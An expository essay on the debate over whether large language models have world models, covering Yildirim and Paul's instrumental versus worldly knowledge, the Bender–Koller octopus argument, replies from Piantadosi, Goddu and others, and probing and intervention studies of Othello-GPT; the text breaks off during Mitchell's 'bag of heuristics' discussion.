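# Ilker Yildirim and the debate over whether large language models have world models

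## What Yildirim and Paul say language models know

Ilker Yildirim is a cognitive scientist at Yale University who builds computer models of how people see and reason about physical things such as faces, cloth and liquids. The core of his theory is that seeing means building and manipulating "structure-preserving representations" of the physical world, as he put it in a talk abstract for the Vision Sciences Society's *2026 Elsevier/VSS Young Investigator Award* (2026). In 2024 he and the philosopher L. A. Paul applied this idea to large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

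In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2024) asked in what sense LLMs have knowledge. They said LLMs have what they called instrumental knowledge, but left open how much worldly knowledge LLMs have. People have worldly knowledge because they have mental models of things. A rebuttal was published within months, and the article is part of a wider dispute over whether a network that learns from text can represent the world at all.

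An LLM is first trained to predict the next word in a text. Its developers feed it a stretch of text, such as "she put the kettle on and made a pot of", and the network gives a probability to every word (strictly, every word piece) in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the word that came next, "tea", and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers so that "tea" would get a higher probability next time. It repeats this over a large part of the text on the internet. To write, the trained network picks a likely word, adds it to the text and starts again. Most developers also train the network further, on far less data, to follow instructions. Nothing in the procedure deals with kettles as objects, so anything the network has learned about them, it learned because it helped predict words.

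### What counts as a world model

People in AI use the term "world model" in several ways. Yildirim and Paul mean an internal representation that the system uses to act or answer, and that preserves the structure of real things and processes, usually including what causes what.

For example, *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* (Bates, Yildirim and colleagues, 2019) proposes that people predict how liquids pour and splash by running a rough mental simulation of many interacting particles. The researchers compared this to a "game engine in the head", since video games also approximate motion so that it looks natural and takes little computation. The simulation accurately matched people's predictions in two experiments.

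Another possible explanation is that people have simply learned which visual patterns go with thick and thin liquids. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations in *Computational models reveal intuitive physics and statistical cues separately contribute*, a conference presentation from Yildirim's laboratory. People judged how similar two liquids were in viscosity across very different scenes, such as a metal ball falling into a container of liquid and a liquid pouring over an uneven surface. A physics-based model named Ripple explained a substantial part of the judgments that a deep network trained to estimate viscosity from the animations had missed. So people seem to use both the simulation and the visual patterns. Much of the argument over LLMs concerns the same choice of explanations, but with patterns in text instead of visual patterns.

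"Structure-preserving" has an exact meaning, which comes from mathematics, where the word for such a mapping is homomorphism. Let a and b be things in the world, and let f be some way of combining them. Let h assign to each thing the symbol that stands for it, and let g be an operation on the symbols. The mapping h preserves the structure if

h(f(a,b)) = g(h(a),h(b)).

Combining two things and then finding the symbol for the result gives the same symbol as finding the symbol for each thing and then combining the two symbols.

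A map might draw each kilometre of straight road as two centimetres. Two stretches of 3 and 5 kilometres, joined end to end, make 8 kilometres, which the map shows as 16 centimetres. Separately, the map shows the stretches as 6 and 10 centimetres, which also add up to 16. The condition holds, so a traveller can add lengths on the map and rely on the sum. An underground railway map that puts every pair of neighbouring stations two centimetres apart fails this test, because distances measured on it are wrong. It still preserves the order of the stations, which is enough for most passengers. A mapping can keep one kind of structure and lose another, so having a world model can be a matter of degree.

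A map in a drawer also preserves distances, but that doesn't mean the drawer knows the way. Gallistel (2017), in *Learning and Representation*, therefore reserved the word "representation" for a *functioning* homomorphism, one that the system uses in dealing with the thing represented. His example is an animal that finds its way back to the nest by dead reckoning. The animal's position is the sum of all its movements so far. Its brain adds up signals about its speed and direction, so the addition in the brain corresponds to the movement in the world. The animal uses the total to set its course for home. Gallistel pointed out that the total must not decay over time, or the brain would represent the animal as getting nearer to home while it sat still.

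Mueller and Palmer split Gallistel's idea into three conditions in *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, a course text from Basel that draws on Yildirim's teaching at Yale. They illustrated the conditions with the pencil marks a parent makes on a wall to record a child's height. The child's height causes each mark to be where it is, the order and spacing of the marks mirror the heights, and the parent uses the marks, for instance to decide when to buy bigger clothes.

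LLMs look weakest on the first condition. An LLM learns about kettles only from text written by people who have seen them. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller built a well-known objection on this lack of direct contact. Mueller and Palmer's condition is causal in that it concerns how a symbol came to be tied to its object. Yildirim and Paul use "causal" differently. When they call world models causal, they mean that the models capture how one thing brings about another, as a physics engine does when it computes where a struck ball will go. Someone could write a physics engine entirely from textbooks, and it would be causal in this second sense even though no ball had ever acted on it.

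### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Philosophers ordinarily treat knowledge as a relation between a subject and a true proposition. Worldly knowledge is a narrower notion: a subject has worldly knowledge that P *only if* P is about real entities or processes (solid objects, spaces one can move through, other agents) and the subject uses a world model to grasp what P states. For example, two people may both know, in the ordinary sense, that a tall glass tips over more easily than a squat one. If one imagines pushing each glass and the other repeats a sentence she once read in a book, only the first meets this condition. Yildirim and Paul present the condition as necessary, not as a complete definition.

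Yildirim and Paul changed their definition of instrumental knowledge between versions of their paper. In the 2023 preprint, a system knows true propositions instrumentally by virtue of its abilities, including the ability to give coherent answers on a wide range of subjects. The abstract of the published article defines instrumental knowledge as "knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument". The preprint's definition covers any system with the right abilities, however it works inside. The published definition would exclude a machine that gave the same answers by some other method.

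The wordings agree that an LLM's answers have to be, in the published article's phrase, "approximately truth-preserving and relevant". Goddu, Noë and Thompson quoted that phrase in *LLMs don't know anything* in order to attack it. A pocket calculator would not qualify, because it is right only about sums.

Yildirim and Paul think these abilities rest on what they call task structure, the pattern of what a prompt asks for. Given the text "sea: mer, bread: pain, house:", an LLM will continue with "maison" without being told to translate into French. They suggest that the network infers from the prompt what sort of task it faces, and that this inference then shapes its internal activity as it predicts the next word. They think the flexible ability to do this for translating, comparing, summarising and much else may be a new kind of knowledge.

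The claim that LLMs have instrumental knowledge is a weak one. A tester can establish it from an LLM's answers alone, and a critic may well object that "knowledge" here just means good performance. It is harder to determine how far instrumental knowledge *incorporates* world models. The two are compatible. An LLM might give true answers about falling objects by using patterns in text, an internal model of falling, or an incomplete model supplemented by those patterns.

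### The ball and the box

Yildirim and Paul give an example from 2023 using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They asked it whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. In all ten runs, GPT-4 chose the ball on the box, which they count as correct. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", GPT-4 reversed its answer in eight of ten runs.

The first result is enough to credit GPT-4 with instrumental knowledge that a ball on a box is easier to balance. The second casts doubt on whether it has worldly knowledge of the same fact. A person who answers by picturing the objects pictures much the same objects under either pair of names, so changing the names should not change the answer, as it did for GPT-4. Yildirim and Paul take this as a sign that an LLM can answer such a question correctly without a dependable model of the objects involved.

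That seems a fair reading of this pair of prompts, but one pair is weak evidence. Running the same prompt ten times shows how consistently GPT-4 gave an answer, not how well it would have done on balancing problems in general. "Sphere" and "cube" are also geometry terms, so the change of vocabulary may have led the network to treat the prompt as a different kind of task. If so, it could have had a usable model of balancing and failed to apply it. The question also omits the sizes of the objects and whether the lower one is free to roll, which anyone working out the physics would want to know. The example is now dated, and a newer model's success on both versions would prove little, because the question and its answer have been in print since 2023 and may be in its training text.

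### From text to the world

If an LLM has something like a world model, it must have built that model from words. Yildirim and Paul propose that it could do this through compression.

Training a network to predict text also trains it to compress text, because an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits to store a word to which the predictor gave probability p. A word expected with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a word expected with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The shortest description of a body of data is often a description of the process that produced it. Suppose a book lists how far thousands of dropped stones fell and how long they took: 5 metres in 1 second, 20 metres in 2 seconds, 45 metres in 3 seconds, and so on. Memorising the list takes far more room than storing the rule that the distance in metres is five times the square of the time in seconds (rounding gravity to 10 metres per second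 squared), and the rule also covers stones the book leaves out. In the same way, a network trained to predict a vast amount of text might find regularities in the world that lie behind what people write.

The last step is the weak one, because the text was produced by people, who write fiction, make mistakes and leave out what every reader already knows. A compact account of how they write about stones need not include how stones fall. Training is also not guaranteed to find the shortest description, and a large network has room for many narrow rules of thumb that together do nearly as well. Yildirim and Paul acknowledged that the idea of LLMs acquiring causal abstractions of the world takes "a leap of faith", an admission that Goddu and colleagues emphasized. There was already some evidence that such a leap can be justified, at least for a small and tidy world. Othello-GPT, a network trained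 only on lists of moves from a board game, turned out to hold a record of the board in its internal activity.

### Why a world model might be partial

A complete model of the world would be useless even to a person, because it would take too long to run. Yildirim and Paul expect that if LLMs recover knowledge of the world, they do so through a "resource-rational" tradeoff, one that makes the best use of limited computing power. Their main example comes from research on how people plan.

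Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked which parts of a problem a person with limited powers ought to bother representing. They called a simplified version of a task a construal. In their mazes each obstacle counts as one cause-effect relationship (try to move there and you are blocked), and a construal c is a choice of some obstacles and not others. The planner works out the best plan for the simplified maze, written π_c, and then has to carry it out in the real one. The value of the representation is

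VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c),

where U(π_c) is how well the plan does in the *real* maze and C(c) is the number of obstacles represented. A planner who leaves out a wall that matters pays for it by walking into the wall.

In a hypothetical maze with three obstacles, A blocks the direct route, B stands on the way around A, and C is in a far corner.

| Obstacles represented | Score of the plan in the real maze | Cost | Value |
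|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| A and B | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| A, B and C | 12 | 3 | 9 |

The best choice is to represent A and B and ignore C, although C is in plain view. This choice also depends on the penalty for a collision. If bumping into B lost the planner only half a point, representing A alone would score 11.5 − 1 = 10.5, and it would be best to ignore B too.

People behaved much as the formula predicts. In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues had 161 participants steer a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. Participants reported more awareness of the obstacles that the formula would include. Such reports depend on people's impressions of their own attention, so a later experiment used a stricter measure. Participants saw the obstacles only before they began to move, and afterwards they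 had to pick which of two possible obstacles had been in the maze. Some mazes contained an obstacle that mattered for the plan but lay far from the best path, so the researchers could distinguish an obstacle's usefulness from its closeness to the route. The formula predicted both accuracy and confidence, and removing it from a statistical model with ten rival predictors worsened the fit more than removing any of the others. The researchers did not try to explain how people find a good construal without first considering everything they end up leaving out.

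A person facing a maze can fit the construal to that maze, but in an LLM the tradeoff happens implicitly, over the whole of training, and no one can easily inspect or steer it. The network keeps a detail of the physical world if it improves prediction often enough. Suppose that modelling exactly how honey folds as it lands would save two bits on one sentence in a million, while modelling which way liquids run would save a tenth of a bit on one sentence in a hundred. Averaged over all the text, the second would save 500 times as much. Yildirim and Paul state the tradeoff in words and list the formal treatment of instrumental knowledge among their open questions. Such a treatment most clearly lacks a measure of a representation's complexity. Ho and colleagues could count obstacles, but nobody has said what the corresponding unit would be inside an LLM.

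Even so, Yildirim and Paul's account implies that LLMs should do well when a coarse simulation is enough, such as when judging whether a liquid will run left or right. They should fail most on tasks that both require fine-grained simulation, such as predicting the liquid's detailed path, and seldom come up in training.

The half of this prediction about rare tasks is the weaker test, because a system with no world model, only a large stock of patterns from text, would also do badly on them. Failures on rare tasks therefore can't distinguish a partial model from none. The ball and box example has this weakness, since its second version changed how familiar the words were but not the physics. A more informative test would keep tasks equally rare and vary how much physical detail they need. If accuracy fell steadily as the required detail increased, that would suggest a coarse model reaching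 its limits, though a tester would still have to rule out other reasons the detailed questions were harder. Yildirim and Paul themselves called for benchmarks that vary both the world model's level of detail and the distribution of the training data.

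## Objections that a text-trained model cannot know the world

Yildirim and Paul treat the amount of worldly knowledge in an LLM as measurable. Some critics think an LLM has no such knowledge to measure, because training on text cannot produce it. The best-known version of this argument dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when the leading language models included BERT and GPT-2.

### Form and meaning

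Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, namely what a speaker wants to get across, which they call communicative intent. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, then meaning is a set of pairs

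M ⊆ E × I,

where each pair (e, i) joins an expression to an intent it can evoke. To understand e is to recover i from it.

The same words can serve many intents, so Bender and Koller add a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its standing meaning, the part that stays constant across uses. The standing meaning of "it's cold in here" concerns temperature, but the speaker may want someone to shut the window. A listener works out the standing meaning by knowing the language, then works out the intent by knowing the situation and guessing what the speaker has in mind. The training text contains only the expressions, which Bender and Koller argue is too little to learn either relation from.

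They also apply the argument to programming languages, where meaning hardly depends on who is talking. The meaning of a Java program is the function that takes its inputs to its outputs. They imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without a compiler or sample inputs or outputs, so the training would never include any of the code being run.

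Real code often comes with tests, and a test may specify that a function given 3 and 5 should return 8. A model trained on such tests would have some of the pairs (e, i) in its data, so by these definitions it would no longer be learning from form alone. Ordinary prose rarely includes such pairs. A novelist can write that a woman said it was cold because she hoped someone would shut the window, but this only describes her intent in more words, whereas 8 is the program's actual output.

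Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained *only* to predict strings of text. Chatbots receive further training on people's judgments of their answers, and many also take in images. Strictly speaking, Bender and Koller's argument covers the first stage of a chatbot's training and leaves open what the later stages add.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't visit the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict accurately how B will answer A. It may even notice that certain words turn up in similar places and can stand in for one another, but it still couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects.

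One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. This works while A chats about her day, because small talk is mostly social and replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. O can't try the design because it does not know what "rope" and "coconut" stand for. But B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. O has nothing useful to send. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on it.

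The catapult episode illustrates A's behaviour as much as O's. She accepts O's reply because people who write English normally mean something by it, and she supplies the meaning herself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency "linguistic pareidolia", after the way people see faces in clouds.

Bender and Koller used the bear episode to illustrate their prediction that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. That prediction looks less plausible now that chatbots readily give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Unlike O, which had read only two people's messages, an LLM has read survival guides. A defender of the argument could credit the chatbots' success to the later stages of training or ask for a more sensitive test. The second reply risks making the argument unfalsifiable, since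 a defender could ask for a more sensitive test after every success.

The claim about the coconut is easier to defend, because good advice about coconuts does not show that the adviser could recognise one. The dispute is over how much of the meaning of "coconut", or of knowledge about coconuts, depends on the ability to recognise one.

### Meaning from relations among words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that much of meaning does not depend on reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. They say Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" though none exists, and "perpetual motion machine" though none could exist.

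Their main example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of printed paper, but a stamp could be made of clear glass, be too small to see, or exist only as an online record. Nobody who knows the term has considered all these cases, so a stock of known stamps can't fix its meaning. Very roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. The concept's meaning depends on how it relates to others such as payment, letter and delivery. When credit cards became a form of payment, everyone understood at once that they could buy stamps with them.

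Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. Another example is the equation f = ma, which says how force, mass and acceleration are related. Most people who use it have only a vague idea of what force and mass ultimately are, but their thoughts about it still have meaning. On this view, an LLM has acquired part of the meaning of "postage stamp" if its internal states for stamps, letters and delivery are related in the right way. Finding out whether they are requires examining those states, because knowing the training method is not enough. Piantadosi and Hill count reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some words and not for others.

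Piantadosi and Hill's examples of things that don't exist are more effective against a simple theory of reference than against Bender and Koller, whose definition of meaning ties words to intents and explicitly allows intents about bank accounts or purely imaginary worlds. Piantadosi and Hill's stronger argument is that text might carry enough information to learn concepts from. They point out that people's concepts generated the text, so a learner might work back from the text to the concepts, just as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement.

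They support this with a result from the study of dynamical systems, which shows that one can sometimes reconstruct a system with several dimensions from a record of just one. The state of a swinging pendulum, for example, consists of its position and velocity. A single reading of its position at the bottom of the swing doesn't reveal which way it is moving, but comparing that reading with one taken a moment earlier gives both direction and speed. One can therefore work out the velocities from a list of positions alone.

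Results about pendulums may not apply to people, and no theorem guarantees that people's writing preserves enough information about their thoughts, let alone about the things they were thinking of. Piantadosi and Hill think it plausible that a learner could infer some properties of the real meaning from text. They argue that, at the very least, intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover. This is reason to doubt that such learning is impossible, but it doesn't establish that any particular LLM has recovered anything.

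Yildirim and Paul cite this theory of meaning when they offer machine translation as a plausible case of instrumental knowledge with little or no worldly knowledge. If words get their meaning mainly from other words, an LLM could translate well between two languages by matching their patterns, with little knowledge of the physical world that both describe. An LLM could thus have much of what Piantadosi and Hill call meaning and still lack worldly knowledge, which requires a model of the things words describe.

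### Fluency and functional competence

Yildirim and Paul agree with Bender and Koller that coherent language is not evidence of understanding, but they take "understanding" here to mean knowledge of the physical world, while Bender and Koller mean recovering what a speaker intends. Yildirim and Paul also don't accept that learning from text makes knowledge of the physical world impossible.

They disagree more directly with Kyle Mahowald and colleagues, who distinguished two kinds of competence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities. Functional competence includes knowing about the physical and social worlds and being able to refer to things in them. The distinction draws on evidence that the human brain uses separate regions for language and for other kinds of thinking. Mahowald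 and colleagues argued that LLMs have formal competence but lack functional competence.

Yildirim and Paul think LLMs have something that this division leaves out. An LLM that infers from a prompt that it should summarise, translate or compare is doing more than following the rules of a language, but it isn't necessarily consulting a model of the world. For the question about the ball and the box, they suggest that GPT-4 might have treated the task as comparing how plausible two phrases are, given which words tend to occur together. This would work for common phrases but be less accurate for rarer ones, which fits GPT-4's trouble with spheres and cubes.

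Yildirim and Paul also note that GPT-4 gave compelling answers to some of the examples that Mahowald and colleagues had considered. They argue that fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, cannot easily explain these answers on its own, because it adapts only certain output stages of the network and keeps most of the weights (its internal numbers) frozen.

As a general statement about fine-tuning, this is wrong. One of the two papers they cite for it introduced LoRA, a method that does freeze the original weights. It leaves a table of weights W as it is and adds a correction built from two much thinner tables, so that the network uses

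W + BA

in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The other paper connected a frozen language model to images. But LoRA was designed as a cheaper alternative to full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the network, and even LoRA's corrections usually go into layers throughout the network and not just near its output. OpenAI has not published how it fine-tuned GPT-4 in enough detail to settle which weights changed.

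The number of weights frozen during fine-tuning is a poor guide to where a network acquired its knowledge, since a small change to the weights can have large effects. The amount of data is a better guide. Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so a network is unlikely to pick up most of its information about physical objects during fine-tuning. This argument weakens as developers put more into the later stages of training.

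Their other argument avoids this problem because it concerns networks that have not been fine-tuned. Such a network can sometimes perform about as well as a fine-tuned one if the prompt includes a few worked examples, and its weights don't change while it processes the prompt. Three English words with their French equivalents can show the network that it should translate, but they can't teach it French, so it must have learned French earlier. Likewise, a few solved problems about balancing could show what sort of answer to give without supplying general information about how objects behave. This supports the claim that the first stage of training produces more than grammar, but it doesn't establish whether the network has also learned a model of objects or a large stock of facts about which words go together.

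### Tools, actions and causes

In a letter to the journal that had published the article, Goddu and colleagues reject the idea that an LLM has knowledge of either kind. A map, they note, does not know the way home, and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. The knowledge belongs to the people who make and use such things. Goddu and colleagues argue that an LLM is also a model and therefore a tool. It performs its users' tasks but has no tasks of its own, and its answers count as true and relevant only by the users' standards.

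An LLM differs from a map in a relevant way, because a traveller has to work out the route from a map, whereas an LLM can produce the route itself. But a calculator also works out its answers, and few people would say that it knows arithmetic. Goddu and colleagues think the missing element is an agent with needs and aims, for whom getting the answer right matters, but they largely assume that knowledge requires one. Someone who defines knowledge by reliable abilities, as Yildirim and Paul define instrumental knowledge, will not accept this requirement without further argument.

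The contrast between tools and agents has also become less clear. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for an artificial system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, although people set its objectives and limits. Such a system acts, in a modest sense, without humanlike needs or intentions. It is not much like an abacus, though it is doubtful that its goals are sufficiently its own to satisfy Goddu and colleagues.

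Their second complaint is about the word "instrumental". In psychology, instrumental knowledge is what people and other animals learn from the effects of their own actions, as when a rat learns to press a lever for food. Psychologists contrast it with learning that one thing tends to follow another. Yildirim and Paul apply the term to a system trained to predict what comes next, which is close to the opposite of the established use. The two could choose another name and keep their theory, but the complaint leads to a more serious one about causes.

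Someone who sees coloured lights on a wall in the order green, yellow, red, green, yellow, red can predict that green comes next without knowing that a traffic light outside the window produces the colours, or what would change them. Goddu and colleagues say that no amount of prediction can yield a grasp of what it is to *make* something happen. They cite evidence from developmental psychology that children develop the concept of a cause by experiencing their own and other people's purposeful actions.

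There is a sound statistical point behind this. Imagine a red lamp and a blue lamp, each lit half the time, which match on nine occasions out of ten. Perhaps the red lamp controls the blue one, or perhaps the blue one controls the red. An observer who only watches will find in both cases that

p(blue lit | red lit) = 0.9.

Suppose the observer switches the red lamp on by hand, which statisticians write as do(red lit). If red controls blue, p(blue lit | do(red lit)) is still 0.9. If blue controls red, it is only 0.5, because switching the red lamp on has no effect on the blue one. The observer can therefore tell the two arrangements apart by intervening, although they produce the same record however long the observer watches.

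An LLM's training data differs from that record because people write about what they did as well as what they saw, and they often state causes outright. A report that someone switched on the red lamp and the blue one stayed dark would be evidence that the red lamp does not light the blue one, even for a reader who had never touched either. People learn most of what they know about the causes of earthquakes from other people's accounts. So the lamp example does not show that a system trained on text must lack information about causes.

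Goddu and colleagues could reply that a human reader already has the concept of a cause and uses it to understand the text. This seems to me the centre of the dispute. The evidence from child development does not settle it, because that evidence concerns how humans acquire the concept and leaves open whether there is another way. Asking an LLM what causes what would not settle it either, since the LLM could repeat causal statements from its training text. A test would need new situations in which the right answer depends on what an action would change. In experiments on Othello-GPT, researchers altered the network's internal record of the board, and its moves changed to match. This shows that the record affects the network's output, but not that the network has any grasp of what actions do in the world.

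Yildirim and Paul answered the letter in the same journal in 2024, and Paul returned to the subject alone in January 2026. She named truth, belief and reliability as conditions for instrumental knowledge, and on her account a thermostat does not qualify. This partly answers the worry that any useful device would count as knowing something. It also opens a new objection, since anyone who denies that LLMs are agents will probably deny that they have beliefs. She was firmer about world models than the joint article had been, writing that LLMs do not seem to have them, and she accepted that LLMs lack functional competence.

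### What fluent answers can show

At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and they accuse sceptics of two common fallacies.

One mistake is to go from "an LLM is autocomplete" to "an LLM is *just* autocomplete". A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. Bender and Koller avoid this mistake because they give a reason why predicting text should leave out meaning. Goddu and colleagues are more open to the criticism when they go from "LLMs are tools" to "LLMs know nothing", since a guide dog serves its owner's purposes and still knows things. Goddu and colleagues can answer that a dog also has purposes of its own, but their argument then depends,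 again, on whether knowledge requires such purposes.

The second fallacy is to treat poor performance as proof that a mind is absent. Children give irrelevant answers and adults misremember events, yet nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. This is a fair warning against reading too much into a single odd answer, but it applies less to the ball and box example. Yildirim and Paul used GPT-4's reversal to question whether it had a dependable model of balancing, which is a much narrower question than whether it had a mind. Errors are evidence about a particular ability, though they are seldom conclusive.

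Freire and colleagues object to Cappelen and Dever's use of successful conversation as evidence that LLMs understand language. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, also gave some users the impression that it understood them. Cappelen and Dever respond that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but persists with an LLM. Freire and colleagues reply that LLMs can become less accurate over long conversations, and that even a consistent performance would not show that users are right about what produces it, since a better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

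This last point is correct, but if both a system that understands and one that only seems to would converse convincingly, then a convincing conversation can't show that LLMs lack understanding either. Looking inside the network can at least reduce reliance on a listener's impressions.

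## Othello-GPT and Melanie Mitchell's doubts

A network is easiest to look inside when it is small and researchers know every fact about the world its training data describes, as they can with a board game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello in *Emergent World Representations*, and their experiment became perhaps the most cited evidence that predicting sequences can produce a world model.

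In Othello, two players take turns putting black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. If a row runs black, white, white, empty, Black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. Each move therefore changes squares other than the one played, and a disc can change colour many times.

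Li and colleagues had a computer generate 20 million games by picking legal moves at random. They wrote each game as a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5", and trained a small GPT-type network to predict the next entry. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square outside the centre. The researchers gave it no information about the board, the colours or the rules.

In games outside the training data, the trained network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still 0.02%.

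### Reading the board

After each move, the network's activity at any one layer is a list of 512 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to classify a given square as black, white or empty. Researchers train it on positions where they know the answer and test it on others. A linear probe can only multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. Li and colleagues found that linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer of computation, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer.

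In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained that she was not impressed at first, because a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network trained using the correct boards. The activity of Othello-GPT might contain only a compressed list of the moves, with the probe, rather than Othello-GPT, working out the position from it.

Li and colleagues partly addressed this by also training nonlinear probes on an untrained network, whose activity still carries some information about the moves. These probes got at least 25% of squares wrong, so a nonlinear probe could not work out the board from just any information about the moves. But training might have put the moves into a more convenient form, from which the probe then worked out the board.

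In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt by changing the labels. Their linear probes classified discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the current player, instead of "black" or "white". Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.5% at the last layer they tested.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter. Let s be +1 for a disc of the current player and −1 for one of the opponent's, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when s and t are equal, and white when they differ. Suppose the network's activity contains s and t. To recover the colour, a linear probe would need weights that make

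as + bt + c

positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The two black cases give a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. The two white cases give a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c. So 2c would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A linear probe can still recognise empty squares, about half the board over a whole game, and guess the colours of the rest. That would give roughly the 75% it achieved with the old labels.

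A linear probe is too simple to replay a game from a list of moves, so the network must have done most of that computation. Mitchell says the result made her rethink her position, and that she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen. Using an unsupervised method, which doesn't rely on labelled examples, they reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board.

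### Changing the board

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present. On Gallistel's account, described earlier, a representation must also guide what the system does. Researchers test this with an intervention, changing the activity that seems to stand for a fact and checking whether the output changes as it should.

Li and colleagues gave Othello-GPT part of a game and picked a square, such as one with a white disc. They adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black, and repeated this at each later layer, because later layers also draw on activity from before the change. Then they compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If that board allowed eight moves, they counted the illegal moves among the network's top eight predictions plus the legal moves missing from them. The network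 averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left its activity alone.

The method also worked on boards that no legal game could reach, where it cut the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network could not have copied its answers for those boards from training games. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results more simply, by adding a fixed list of numbers p to the activity x at each layer:

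x′ = x + αp,

where p is the direction their probe had found for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength of the push.

They also found that the network encodes which discs the latest move has flipped, so it represents part of what a move does as well as the resulting position. From about the middle of the game onwards, the network sometimes computed the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, and this grew more common towards the end. Changing the network's internal board still changed its moves in late positions, so it probably combines the board with shortcuts that work when few squares are empty.

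### What Yildirim and Paul concluded

The process that generates Othello training data consists of the board and the rules for changing it, and a network trained only on moves had recovered at least the board. Yildirim and Paul concluded that the leap from predicting words to modelling the world is "a realistic outcome". They also cited work on a network trained on programs in a toy language and on another trained to fill gaps in protein sequences. The second network's activity revealed which parts of the folded protein touch.

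They added three caveats. Othello is a small domain and the training games covered it densely, whereas nobody knows whether even the whole internet covers the physical world well enough. Othello also divides into parts that can each have their own token, such as "E3" for one square, but no word is reserved for one particular way that a glass can tip over. Finally, a world model recovered by predicting text might take too much computation to be useful.

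### Mitchell and the bag of heuristics

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), Mitchell quoted three definitions of a world model, including Yildirim and Paul's, which requires a world model to capture real processes "in algorithmically efficient forms". She concluded from the three that a world model should be causal, abstract, relevant to the system's tasks and not too laborious to use.

She also borrowed a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who ranks models by the questions people can answer with them. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. A simulator that computes gravity can also show how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were five per cent heavier.

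Mitchell accepted that Othello-GPT's record of the board affects its moves and is relevant to its task. She doubted that the record is abstract or efficient, mainly because of *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), a blog post by a group of student researchers whom Nanda had supervised. They found that the network seems to work out the board by combining many narrow rules, each confined to a small area. One unit in the network implements this rule:

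*If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved.*

The four squares lie in a line, and D4 is a centre square, so it always has a disc. The rule is right if the new disc on A4 has trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the move may have been legal because it trapped discs along a different line, in which case B4 and C4 may not have changed. Other rules then have to correct the mistake. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, so the network needs separate rules there.

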